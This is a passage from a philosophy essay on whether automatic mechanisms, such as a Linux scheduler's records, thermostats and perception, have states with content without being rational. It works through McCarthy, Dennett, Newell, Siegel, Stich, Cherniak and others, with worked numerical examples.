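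McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. In his account, the thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He admits that nobody needs any of this to understand a thermostat, and that he makes the claim partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. One small benefit is that the same three beliefs can describe thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

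The time-sharing system, an operating system that let many people use one large computer at once, is a more persuasive example. When a user complains that the system won't run a program, McCarthy suggests that it may believe the user doesn't want to run, has just run, has used up a quota, or needs something that is unavailable. A repairer can often test these possibilities without knowing much about how the system works. Similarly, an engineer fixing the shop's server who asks "what does the monitor think 4711 is?" will find the fault sooner than one who starts by reading all the code.

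McCarthy accepts that a program and its environment together determine everything the program will do, but he gives several reasons to talk about its beliefs even when we have the complete program. We usually can't observe the program's exact state, a simulation might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations can establish a general statement about its behaviour. Beliefs may also be easier to understand than code and closer to what the designer had in mind, and they may be the best way to describe how two programs differ.

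These are good reasons for engineers to talk this way, but McCarthy says they are all epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out. A being who could take in every detail of the server at once would not need to talk this way. So the usefulness test doesn't show that the machine has beliefs, any more than the usefulness of saying that a river "wants" to reach the sea shows that it has wants.

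The case for ascribing belief depends more on the legitimacy test, which is harder to apply. A receptionist who believes that a visitor has just been seen can mention it to a colleague, doubt it when the visitor complains, and use it to guess when the visitor will leave. The time-sharing system's record may affect only a user's place in the queue, so it is unclear whether "believes he has just run" expresses the same information in both cases. McCarthy refuses to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he wants to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. That is reasonable for qualities a system can have without the others, but a critic will say that belief isn't one of them. Someone who wants to show only that the record has content doesn't need to settle this dispute.

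McCarthy also gives only partial support to the view that there can be content without rationality. He says that a set of ascribed beliefs should contain the obvious consequences of its members, be as consistent as possible, change in reasonable ways, and include no more beliefs than we need, which keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones. If we ascribe goals too, we can also expect the machine's behaviour to be "somewhat rational", in that it does what it believes will achieve them. He doesn't require the machine to reason, and he notes that the thermostat does not. But we still use some standards of rationality to decide what a machine believes, which is close to what defenders of the rationality requirement have in mind.

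McCarthy's criteria might allow several different sets of beliefs for one machine. He compares the problem to breaking a cipher, where a very short message may have several solutions but a longer one almost never does. A thermostat is like a very short message, and he says it isn't clear whether to give it beliefs about being too cold or about the actual temperature. An operating system is like a much longer message, because any interpretation of the charged time has to fit the weights, the queue, the separate run-time entry and the treatment of new processes. These constraints were enough to rule out the obvious interpretation, but they don't necessarily leave only one.

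### Records that nobody reads

Sloman (1994) points out that a self-tuning operating system holds information about its processes that only the computer knows and uses. This bears on the objection that the records mean something only to the people who read them.

Linux's scheduler fits the remark well. The kernel can print a line about each process, which in the code in Molnar's *Commit b41bbb33* includes the charged time, the deadline, the number of times the process has been switched, and a letter for whether it is eligible. An engineer might read these lines when something goes wrong, but the charged times change many times a second, and on most days nobody sees any of them. If the kernel could not print them, it would schedule processes exactly as before.

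So people don't contribute to the meaning of a charged time by reading the number. They may have contributed to it earlier, by designing the scheduler. Whether the content then belongs to the programmers is a separate question.

### The description without content

Someone who doubts that the records have content can describe the computer in purely physical terms. Certain memory cells hold certain voltages. A circuit combines them with other voltages, and the result determines where the processor reads its next instructions. This description doesn't mention processes, shares or mistakes, but with enough detail it would let us predict everything the computer does, including the end of the backup.

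An explanation in terms of voltages is limited because it applies to only one computer at a time. Another make of processor has different circuits, and even the same computer may store the record in different memory cells tomorrow. The voltages alone don't show why all these machines run the first process next. McCarthy made the same point about thermostats.

But the doubter can move up a level and talk about stored numbers. The machine holds the numbers 6 and 18.3, picks the smaller, and starts the instructions that go with it. This description is true on any processor, and it includes no claim that the numbers are about anything. McCarthy's account of levels helps the doubter. He observes that a programmer can ignore the circuits completely because the values at the higher level determine what happens next, whereas ascribing mental structure to people or goals to a society always gives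 a highly incomplete system. If ascribing beliefs to an operating system also gives a highly incomplete system, the description in numbers predicts better and has much of the generality that made ascribing beliefs attractive.

The doubter's description includes every step, but it doesn't explain why those steps produce fair shares. Picking the smaller of two numbers is fair only if the numbers keep in step with how long each process has run. The doubter can add that they do, because a clock drives them, and that they stop doing so when the larger computer pauses the server. This explains both the success and the failure. The expanded description comes close to what Sloman means by a fact sensor, but it mentions only causes and correlations, and the doubter can fairly ask what the word "about" would add.

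The description by numbers leaves out only the mistake. The monitor read 4711, the kernel looked up 4711, and the process with that number ended, all as the instructions required. To say that the signal reached the *wrong* process, we have to add something, which might be the content of the number in the file or only what the shop wanted. In the case of the tape drive, we could instead mention what the kernel needs to keep running.

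Even if a complete description can leave out content, it doesn't follow that there is none. Presumably a person's brain can also be completely described by mentioning only cells and chemicals, and nobody could find a mistaken belief in that description by looking at the chemicals. If that showed that Linux's records are about nothing, it would also show that the engineer's beliefs about Linux are about nothing.

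## Whether automatic processes escape rational assessment

Even if the scheduler's records are about processes, they refute the rationality requirement only if the scheduler is not rational. To show that it isn't, Sloman says little more than that reactive mechanisms simply react. Other philosophers and psychologists have better arguments, mostly about human perception. Perception is about as automatic as the scheduler, but it happens in people, whom we call rational or irrational.

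### Pink elephants and unequal lines

The philosopher John Pollock wanted to build a program that reasons as a rational agent would, so he had to decide which parts of thinking a theory of rationality should cover. In *Rational Cognition*, he leaves out vision. Someone who sees pink elephants, he says, may be "sick or demented or inebriated but not thereby irrational". Seeing the elephants is only a symptom of such a condition, but if the person bought hay for them, we might call that irrational, depending on what else the person knew.

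Pollock's explanation is that we can't observe our own vision at work. He holds that rational norms describe what we know how to do when we think, much as rules of grammar describe what speakers know how to do. A golfer can often feel a swing going wrong, and people can often notice a bad step in their reasoning and take it back. Nobody can do this with the processing that turns light into a view of a room. Pollock sees no point in saying that norms govern such processing when we could just say that certain principles describe how it works.

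This exempts vision, but not because vision is automatic, since Pollock thinks that reasoning is largely automatic too. Suppose we had to consult a rule before moving from "that looks red" to "that is red". We would first need a justified belief that this is one of our rules, and another that the thing does look red. Getting those beliefs would mean consulting more rules, and so on forever. At some point we must just follow the rules, as a cyclist turns the handlebars without consulting anything. If Pollock is right, being automatic isn't enough to exempt a process from rational criticism, or all reasoning would be exempt.

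Self-monitoring can't be the whole explanation either, though rational assessment may require it. Many servers have memory that detects and corrects its own errors, but nobody thinks this makes the memory rational.

The Müller-Lyer illusion gives us another reason to exempt vision. Two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. As Majeed explains in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision is encapsulated, meaning that it can draw on only a limited store of information, whatever else the person knows. Someone who measures the lines carefully and still *believes* that one is longer is being irrational, but it is normal to still *see* one as longer. Since the evidence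 and the error are the same in both cases, standards of good reasoning seem to apply to the belief but not to the experience. The illusion doesn't show whether those standards apply to experiences that a person's beliefs can change.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West would exempt all subsystems from rational assessment, because they hold that only a whole organism can be rational or irrational. A system for recognizing faces can be judged on speed and accuracy, but only the person who has it has competing goals to balance. This view works well for animals but is less helpful for computers, because it isn't obvious what the whole is. It could be the kernel, the server, or the shop with all its staff. If it is the shop, the whole is fairly rational, and a defender of the rationality requirement can say that the scheduler's records get their content from the shop's rationality.

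### An experience shaped by a belief

Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. When she sees him, his face is neutral, but her belief makes it look angry to her. She concludes that she was right. Does how his face looks to her give her a good reason to think so?

Susanna Siegel, in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), argues that being automatic doesn't exempt a process from rational assessment, and that Jill's experience can itself be irrational. In some versions of the case, Jill only fears that Jack is angry. New Books Network's *Susanna Siegel, "The Rationality of Perception"* presents a version in which she believes it, which makes the circularity easier to see. If Jill's experience supported her belief as strongly as experiences usually do, an unfounded belief could become well founded by causing its own evidence.

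Siegel claims that the influence of Jill's belief makes her experience weaker as evidence, even though Jill has no idea that anything is wrong. Siegel explains this weakness by treating the experience as the conclusion of a bad inference. We can criticize a belief inferred from an unjustified belief, and on her view we can criticize Jill's experience for the same reason.

One objection is that Jill doesn't infer anything, since she isn't aware of taking one thing to support another. Siegel replies that inference doesn't need such awareness. Suppose you are watching a post office clerk and it strikes you that she is kind. You have responded to her tone of voice and the way she handles the packages without knowing it. Siegel counts this as an inference, and it seems fair to ask whether it is a good one. Even if Siegel is wrong about Jill, the example suggests that an inference can be automatic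 and still be open to criticism.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objects that the world initiates perception, whereas the mind initiates inference. He adds that experience is passive, unlike judging, which is something we do. Siegel (2018), in a summary and defence of her book, answers that deliberation can't change many of our beliefs either, and we still criticize those. Being unable to shake off a prejudice doesn't make someone reasonable. So passivity alone doesn't protect experiences from criticism.

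Pautz (2018), in *The Arationality of Perception*, raises a harder problem. Suppose that while Jill is looking at Jack, an evil scientist takes control of her brain and keeps her experience exactly the same, so that her belief no longer causes it. On Siegel's view, Jill now has a better reason to think that Jack's face has angry features, though the face looks the same to her and she has learned nothing. Pautz finds this clearly false. He would say that Jill's belief about the face was rational from the start but wasn't knowledge, because she formed it in an unsafe way.

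Pautz also doubts that there are enough norms for experiences. In the waterfall illusion, something seems to move without changing its position. Believing a contradiction like that would be irrational, but nobody thinks rationality requires us to stop having the illusion. Siegel agrees about the illusion but replies that norms about evidence might apply to experiences even if norms about consistency do not.

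Siegel supports her verdict on Jill with real cases in which American police officers shot black men or boys and said the victims had looked dangerous. Protesters thought the officers' beliefs were unreasonable. Siegel thinks the protesters should not change their minds even if they learn that racist attitudes made the officers hallucinate a threat.

This is a persuasive criticism of the officers, but we may be able to explain it without criticizing their experiences. When a drunk driver brakes too late, we blame the driver for the slow reaction because of the drinking, but we don't call the reflex irrational. The philosopher Errol Lord similarly says that perceptions can show an intellectual vice even if they are arational. Siegel asks in what sense they could then be arational, since such a vice reflects badly on someone's rationality. The driver example suggests that a reflex can be arational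 and still reflect badly on someone because of what they did earlier.

It is also unclear how often beliefs change what people see. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Rationality of Perception* points out that a person's outlook might change only their judgement about a visual experience, not the experience itself. If so, Jill has made an ordinary irrational judgement, perhaps an automatic one. Siegel accepts that whether her cases are psychologically realistic is still disputed.

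Even if Siegel is right about Jill, her argument may not apply to simple machines. Siegel says that many of the low-level processes psychologists call "inference" are not inferences in her sense, and that the Müller-Lyer experience doesn't seem to have any flaw beyond being inaccurate. The flaw in Jill's experience, by contrast, comes from an outlook she had no good grounds for.

Suppose the shop's monitor ignored new time stamps from any program it had marked "stopped". The entry would then sustain itself, rather like Jill's belief. An engineer would call this a bug. It's hard to see what calling it irrational would add, since the monitor has no standing as a reasoner that the bug could damage.

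### Combining sight and touch

If automatic processes escape criticism for bad reasoning, they should presumably escape praise for good reasoning too. But some perception matches what a statistician would recommend. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this by having people look at a ridge while holding it between finger and thumb.

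Sight and touch each provide an estimate of the ridge's height, and each estimate varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. The variance measures how much. Suppose that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that no height is more likely than any other beforehand. The best estimate is then a weighted average, in which the weight of each sense is proportional to the inverse of its variance:

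weight of sight = (1 / variance of sight) / (1 / variance of sight + 1 / variance of touch)

If the variance is 4 for sight and 16 for touch (in square millimetres), sight gets a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, and touch gets 0.2. For a ridge that looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 millimetres. Its variance is (4 × 16) / (4 + 16) = 3.2, which is lower than that of either sense alone, so touch is worth including even though it is much less reliable.

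Four participants saw virtual ridges through stereo glasses and felt them through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. This setup let the researchers make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. They also added visual noise to make sight less reliable. On each trial, the participants said which of two ridges was taller.

By touch alone, participants could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the average height. By sight alone, this threshold rose from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. Since the thresholds are proportional to the square roots of the variances, the rule predicts that the weight of sight should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15. Ernst and Banks found that the actual weights were close to the predicted ones, and that people who used both senses were about as precise as the rule predicts. The noise level changed randomly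 from trial to trial and each ridge was present for only a second, so the weights must have adjusted within that second. No participant noticed that the two heights ever differed.

Four people judging one property is a small basis for a theory of perception, and Ernst and Banks say researchers should test the rule on other properties. If the rule does hold generally, would that make perception rational, or only well designed?

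A surveyor who averaged two measurements by the same rule would be reasoning well. The participants' nervous systems also gave more weight to better evidence, which is a large part of what we mean by responding to reasons. The nervous system need not calculate any variances to do this. Ernst and Banks suggest that each nerve cell could respond most strongly to one height, so that a clear view produces a sharp peak of activity and touch produces a broader one. Multiplying the two patterns would give a peak closer to the sharper one. But something equally simple may be happening in the surveyor's brain, so the simplicity of the mechanism doesn't settle whether it responds to reasons.

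A more important difference appears when the assumptions behind the rule are false. The rule is optimal only if both senses are measuring the same thing, and in the experiment they often weren't. The surveyor would be irrational to keep the average after learning that the instruments were pointing at different walls. Ernst and Banks suggest that the nervous system may discount one sense when the conflict is large, but they leave open what happens when people know about the conflict. If the ridge still seemed 56.8 millimetres tall to someone who knew about the trick, we would treat this like the Müller-Lyer illusion, as the result of a process that suits normal conditions rather than of bad reasoning. "Optimal" would then describe the design of the process, which is where Sloman told us to look for rationality.

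Siegel argues, however, that we can sometimes criticize the weights themselves. On a scale of anger from 0 to 10, Jill might expect Jack to be at 8 while the light from his face indicates 2. If her expectation has a weight of 0.1, his face will look like a 2.6. If it has a weight of 0.8, his face will look like a 6.8. It might be sensible to give expectations more weight in thick fog, but Jill can see Jack clearly, so nothing justifies giving so little weight to what she sees.

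The philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks of the brain as a prediction machine, agrees with Siegel that experiences can be rational or irrational. But he thinks we can judge people only as whole "cognitive engines", by whether they stay open to correction over time. Siegel replies with the example of someone who concludes that the guests left a party at midnight because they feared getting sunburn from the snacks. This is a bad inference even if the person gives it up as soon as somebody objects. She is right about that inference, but the comparison supports her case about Jill only if the weights in perception work like premises that Jill reasons from, which Peacocke and Pautz would not accept.

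### Whether rationality needs conscious reflection

One might think perception is exempt from rational assessment simply because rationality belongs to conscious thought. The philosopher Ernest Sosa comes close to this view. He contrasts beliefs that are "implicit and merely functional" with those we reach by conscious judgement, where he says our rational nature shows itself most fully.

Kornblith (2019), in *Our Rational Nature*, tests this view on the example of his own walk across campus. He thinks about what to teach in next semester's seminar while steering around students who are looking at their phones. On Sosa's view, Kornblith's rationality shows most fully in the thinking, not the steering.

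Kornblith objects that conscious thought is only a small part of what makes his choice of a topic to teach rational. Three topics come to mind, although he could teach many others. If the three had come up at random, the best of them might have been a poor choice, however carefully he compared them. A process he wasn't aware of must have picked out sensible candidates, and his choice is rational partly because it did.

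Kornblith also argues that reflection gives us an inaccurate picture of our own thinking. People who compare goods laid out on a table tend to prefer the one furthest to the right, but they sincerely give other reasons for their preference. Kornblith concludes that we reconstruct our reasons by inference and mistake the result for direct observation. Some other experiments he cites concern social priming, a field with a poor record of replication, but his argument doesn't depend on them. If he is right, his argument also undermines Pollock's explanation, which exempted vision because we can observe our reasoning but not our vision. On Kornblith's account, we don't directly observe either.

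This is a strong case against limiting rationality to conscious reflection, but it doesn't show that the steering is rational. A good night's sleep might also improve Kornblith's choice, and sleep isn't rational. He mainly argues that it is too early to decide, because the answer depends on the architecture of the mind. If thinking turns out to work by association in a network rather than by steps that follow an argument, we may have to conclude either that inference doesn't exist or that it is very different from what we supposed. In the second case, automatic processing might be as rational as anything else we do.

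### Persons, designs, beliefs and processes

Some of these disagreements arise because people apply the word "rational" to different things. A *person* is rational if they generally think and act well given what they know. In this sense, automatic processes are trivially neither rational nor irrational, since no process is a person. This does not refute the rationality requirement, because a blink may still get any content it has from the rational person who blinks. The scheduler is a better test case because it isn't part of a person.

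A *design* is rational if there are good reasons to choose it for the job. Majeed describes an even broader sense, from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, in which anything is rational to the extent that it fulfils its function. Automatic processes can be assessed in both senses. For example, Linux's developers can have good or bad reasons for preferring EEVDF to the older scheduler. But a corkscrew can also be well designed, so this kind of rationality has little to do with reasoning. If good design were enough to meet the rationality requirement, the scheduler could meet it, and the requirement would no longer rule out content in mechanisms that don't reason.

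A *belief* is rational if the believer holds it on good grounds. In this sense, the premise that automatic processes escape rational assessment is false as a general claim, since some snap judgements are irrational. Simple machines may still be exempt. Even if McCarthy is right that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, a faulty sensor would make that belief false but not unreasonable.

A *process* is rational if it moves from one state to another as good reasoning would, and if we could fairly call it bad reasoning when it fails to. The automatic inference about the clerk qualifies, while Jill's experience is disputed. The combination of sight and touch meets the first condition but probably not the second. If someone's nervous system gave touch far too much weight, we would send them to a neurologist rather than argue with them. The scheduler is similar, since a programmer can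 fix it but nobody can give it a reason to change. Step 3 of the argument therefore survives, as long as it is a claim about particular mechanisms like the scheduler and not about everything that runs automatically.

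## The argument that content comes from rational interpretation

If only rational things have states with content, the scheduler's records aren't about anything. Two well-known arguments for limiting content to rational things start with an interpreter, someone who watches a person, an animal or a machine and tries to work out what it believes and wants. According to both, the interpreter can't find any beliefs without assuming that the thing is rational. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses both arguments, after discussing a computer that plays chess.

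### Three ways to predict a chess computer

If you are playing against the computer, you could in principle predict its next move by using the laws of physics to trace the currents through its circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance. The calculation would be impractically long, so people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns. For example, they predict that typing will do nothing because the machine isn't plugged in.

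You could instead work through the program's instructions and expect the computer to follow them. This is the design stance, which you also take when you expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. It lets you ignore what the machine is made of, but your prediction will fail if a part breaks.

According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent did better to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. In doing so, the opponent takes the intentional stance, treating the computer as having information about the board and goals such as checkmate, and working out the most reasonable thing for it to do. Dennett calls anything we can predict and explain from this stance an "intentional system".

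Unlike the design stance, the intentional stance requires assuming that the chess program is a good one. If a bug makes the computer give away its queen every tenth game, someone who expects the best move can't predict this, though someone who has read the program can.

The stance does allow for mistakes that come from bad information. The scheduler on the paused server, for example, charges a process for time when the process wasn't running. We can treat the scheduler as aiming at fair shares but misinformed about this process. Given that misinformation, the reasonable thing to do is to make the process wait, as the scheduler does.

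Dennett calls doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs misplaced, because his definition of an intentional system requires only that ascribing beliefs to the computer helps us to predict it. We can call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and get the same predictions. He adds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who uses this strategy to predict or explain it. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

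### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell connected knowledge with rationality even more tightly. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from voltages up through bits to the symbols of a program, and each level has its own laws of behaviour. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed another level above the program, where the computer is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. The law at this level is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

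Newell then defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that this principle yields its behaviour. Under this definition, only an agent that is rational in his sense can have knowledge. He says it is unclear in what sense anything else could have knowledge.

The principle often fails to settle what an agent will do. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. She knows that a tiger is behind one and a beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry, is behind the other, and she signals to him which to open. Even if we knew everything she knows and wants, we couldn't say which door she chose, because her goals conflict. Newell therefore calls his level "radically incomplete" and says that we often have to go down to the program level to predict what an agent will do.

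He nevertheless insists that the level really exists and isn't just a point of view, whereas Dennett makes being an intentional system depend on a predictor. So one can tie knowledge to rationality without holding that beliefs are only a convenient way of talking.

### The man under the tree

A man is standing under a tree in the rain. The obvious explanation is that he wants to stay dry and believes the tree will shelter him. But he might want to get wet and believe, wrongly, that the drips from the leaves will soak him faster than the open rain. Or he might want to get wet, know that he would get wetter in the open, and irrationally stay under the tree. We could ask him, but his answer is good evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth.

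The argument from indeterminacy builds on cases like this:

1. What people do shows what they believe only if we make assumptions about what they want, and it shows what they want only if we make assumptions about what they believe.
2. So any behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and desires.
3. People do believe some things and not others, so something must rule out most of these pairs.
4. Only the assumption that people are largely rational can do this.
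5. So only something largely rational has beliefs and desires.

The philosopher W. V. Quine applied a similar idea to translation. A linguist studying an unknown language might notice that its speakers agree to every sentence of the form "*q* ka bu *q*". If the linguist translated "ka" as "and" and "bu" as "not", the speakers would be agreeing to contradictions. Under Quine's principle of charity, the linguist should look for another translation, such as "or" for "ka", which would make the sentences obviously true.

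David Lewis and Donald Davidson, who both studied with Quine, extended the principle from translating sentences to ascribing beliefs and desires. Davidson's interpreter starts from people's observable behavior, especially which sentences they accept as true. Lewis's interpreter may use every physical fact about a person, including facts about the brain, so on his version the indeterminacy can't be due merely to our inability to see inside people's heads.

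Step 4 depends on what "rational" means. If a rational person is someone who reasons well, the assumption rules out the man who stays under the tree for no reason, but not the man with the mistaken theory about drips, who is acting sensibly given what he wants and believes. To rule him out, we also have to assume that people's beliefs are mostly true and their desires mostly normal. Dennett does assume this, saying that in general people's beliefs and desires must be the ones they "ought to have" in their circumstances. Used this way, "rational" covers much that has nothing to do with reasoning.

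The move to step 5 also needs a further assumption. Astronomers may be able to detect a distant planet only when it passes in front of its star, but some planets never do. Similarly, interpreters might need to assume rationality to *find out* what someone believes, even if some irrational creatures have beliefs that nobody can identify. Lewis and Davidson can justify the move because they think what people believe is whatever the best interpretation of them would ascribe. Someone who thinks beliefs are states inside the head that interpreters have to discover has no reason to agree.

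### Why beliefs alone predict nothing

Dennett's other argument is about prediction. A mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. We expect the mouse to go right, even if we know nothing about its training. But we have to assume more than that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left and that it had better not go left if there is. We also have to assume that it will put these two beliefs together and act on the result. Otherwise it might do anything. The argument goes like this:

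1. There is no point in ascribing beliefs to something unless this helps us to predict what it will do.
2. It helps only if we assume that the thing draws conclusions from its beliefs and acts on them.
3. To assume this is to assume that the thing is rational.
4. So there is no point in ascribing beliefs to something unless we assume that it is rational.

Without this assumption, Dennett says, "we will have acquired no predictive power at all". He doesn't imagine the mouse going through a list of logical truths. We get the same predictions whether we describe it as believing that it should avoid the left if there is a cat there, or as having a rule that takes it straight from seeing a cat on the left to going right. But he says some of the logic has to take the form of rules, because a creature with only beliefs would need a further belief about what follows from them, then another about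 what follows from that one, and so on. Pollock used a similar regress to show that reasoning must be largely automatic.

Dennett accepts that no actual creature is perfectly rational. If we found one that reasoned well about food but badly about danger, we could use separate rules for the two subjects. But the more exceptions we added, the clumsier our predictions would become, until we stopped talking about its beliefs and went back to the design stance.

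It is hard to deny that beliefs predict actions only if we assume something about what the believer does with them. It is less clear why we must assume that the believer acts reasonably. If a mouse reliably ran towards whatever it saw as dangerous, we could predict its behaviour just as well.

### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

A boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. On Dennett's account, the customer should first look for an unusual belief or desire. Perhaps the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or he wants to cheat. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, points out that nobody thinks this way. We assume the boy isn't very good at sums yet. We can easily say what he believes, even though we explain his action by a mistake in his reasoning.

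The problem is worse in cases of blame. Stich imagines Oscar, an engineer who has to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. One day there is an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that every safety engineer knows is a sign of danger, but nobody could have derived it from the data until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so an ideally rational Oscar would have believed the equation and would be to blame. The real Oscar plainly didn't believe it and isn't to blame.

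Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. The hard line keeps the assumption of ideal rationality and plays down the exceptions. When people contradict themselves, for instance, Dennett says there is no coherent account of what they believe. Stich answers that there is nothing incoherent about describing a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. He also notes that psychologists have studied errors in reasoning for years, and that most of their hypotheses would make no sense if the hard line were right.

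Evolution gives the hard line some support. Dennett argues that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, and that a system that produced mostly false ones wouldn't deserve to be called a belief system. Stich replies that natural selection favours *useful* beliefs. An animal that gets ill from one berry and then avoids everything similar may have many false beliefs about which berries are poisonous, but it will do very well if there is plenty of other food. A defender could say that the animal believes only that such berries *might* be poisonous, which is true. The same difficulty arose with the walker who jumps away from a stick. Stich's other point is safer. A method can usually give true answers and still be bad reasoning, so even if our beliefs were guaranteed to be true, we might not be rational.

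The soft line allows a believer to be less than ideally rational. Dennett was wary of this in 1971. Suppose, he said, that a population of poor chess players made three illegal moves in an average game without anyone noticing. We would say that they were playing chess badly, not that they were playing a different game whose rules permit three illegal moves. Similarly, he thought, we shouldn't build a permitted number of errors into our account of belief.

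This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that common errors are not errors. But the example also counts against the hard line, because the poor players are still playing chess. If people can play chess while breaking some of its rules, they can presumably have beliefs while breaking some of the rules of reasoning.

Stich would drop the ideal altogether. On his view, when we say that someone believes that it is raining, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say sincerely, "It is raining". Two states can be similar in that they lead to similar conclusions. This explains why the boy's bad arithmetic doesn't puzzle us, since we make such mistakes ourselves. It also explains why we struggle to say what people believe when their errors are very strange. Stich's example is a man who has memorized the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes.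 He sees the light flash and is paying attention, but says that evacuating never occurred to him.

Stich's view removes rationality from the account of belief, but it doesn't support attributing beliefs to the scheduler. A charged time leads to almost none of the conclusions that a person would draw from "this process has had more than its share". By Stich's standard, a charged time is a much worse candidate for a belief than anything in a confused person's mind.

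### How much rationality is enough

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, defends something like the soft line. He agrees with Dennett that we can predict nothing from someone's beliefs if having them requires no rationality at all. Suppose believing something meant only being willing to say yes to it. We could then predict only what the believer would say. Someone could believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining and that they are standing below the dam, without ever concluding that they should run.

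But ideal rationality is no better, because nobody has it. Many mathematicians have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms they accept. Cherniak observes that their failure to find out doesn't show that they don't believe the axioms. Even a creature that could use the whole galaxy's resources until the end of the universe would have limited memory and time. Trying to be ideally rational would also be foolish, because checking all one's beliefs for consistency would leave no time for necessities such as eating.

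That leaves minimal rationality. Cherniak says that believers must attempt *some* of the actions that would serve their desires if their beliefs were true, draw some of the useful conclusions from their beliefs, and remove some of the contradictions. They must also not do too many things that make no sense given their beliefs, because even a creature that moved at random would eventually do something that suited any given belief.

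"Some" is vague, and Dennett had asked what would guide our choice of a standard below perfect rationality. Cherniak answers that psychology can, because we know roughly which inferences people find easy and which beliefs they are likely to recall together, and so which failures to expect. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, gives the example of Smith, who holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. Cherniak explains that Smith has stored one fact among ways to start fires and the other among ways to see in the dark. He was looking for light, so he never thought of the two facts together. This explains his disastrous lapse while allowing that he still had all of these beliefs.

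Davidson doubted that anything could convince us that someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. Cherniak thinks this is false, and that inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do. But Davidson also wrote that believers need only "a large degree" of consistency, which is much closer to Cherniak's view.

Minimal rationality is the most defensible version of the requirement so far, but it also makes it harder to say whether a simple mechanism qualifies. Cherniak allows that a young child who cannot yet speak makes an inference just by acting suitably on its beliefs and desires. If that is enough, the scheduler might seem to infer something each time it picks a process. But it never checks its records for contradictions. Cherniak offers his conditions as necessary for having beliefs and leaves open whether they are sufficient,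 so meeting them would not be enough to show that the scheduler has beliefs.

Cherniak also makes an observation that helps Sloman. Believers have to select which inferences to attempt, and they can't do this entirely by inference, or they would never start. Cherniak concludes that unconscious mechanisms that involve no reasoning must do much of the selecting. So every rational believer depends on arational mechanisms that respond to what would be useful. This doesn't show that the states of those mechanisms have content, but a defender of the rationality requirement will have to explain why they don't.

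### Whether the constraint has to be rationality

Even if an interpreter needs some way to narrow down the possibilities, we can ask why it must be the assumption of rationality. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pressed this question using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. If a person's preferences fit together in certain ways, we can describe that person as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and as choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Zynda showed that we can also describe the same preferences using degrees of belief that break those laws.

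A small example shows how. Ann is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and she values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 8 | 5 |
| Leaves it at home | 0 | 7 |

If her degree of belief in rain is 0.3, the expected value of taking the umbrella is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. The expected value of leaving it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so she takes it.

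Now replace each degree of belief *p* with a new number:

*b* = 9*p* + 1

Ann's degree of belief is now 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for no rain, and it would be 10 for something certain. By the laws of probability, the numbers for rain and no rain should add up to the number for certainty, but they add up to 11. Suppose that she also uses a different rule for choosing. She multiplies each value by the new degree of belief, adds up the results, and then subtracts the sum of the values:

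- Taking the umbrella: 3.7 × 8 + 7.3 × 5 − (8 + 5) = 53.1
- Leaving it: 3.7 × 0 + 7.3 × 7 − (0 + 7) = 44.1

Both results are nine times the old ones, and they always will be, so Ann will make the same choices whichever description we use. Her preferences therefore can't show that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

But the second Ann may not be irrational. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, which builds on Zynda's example, asks whether such alternatives are different psychological models or only different notations. In this example they seem to be different notations, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and adjusting the formulas to match. If so, the second interpretation is just another way of describing a rational person, and the example doesn't give us an irrational interpretation that works equally well.

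Ordinary biases make a better case. Suppose Ann's brother always underestimates the chance of rain when he has planned a picnic. We can predict that he will leave his umbrella at home on picnic days and take it on others. We are ascribing an irrational belief to him, and we predict his behavior better than if we assumed he was rational.

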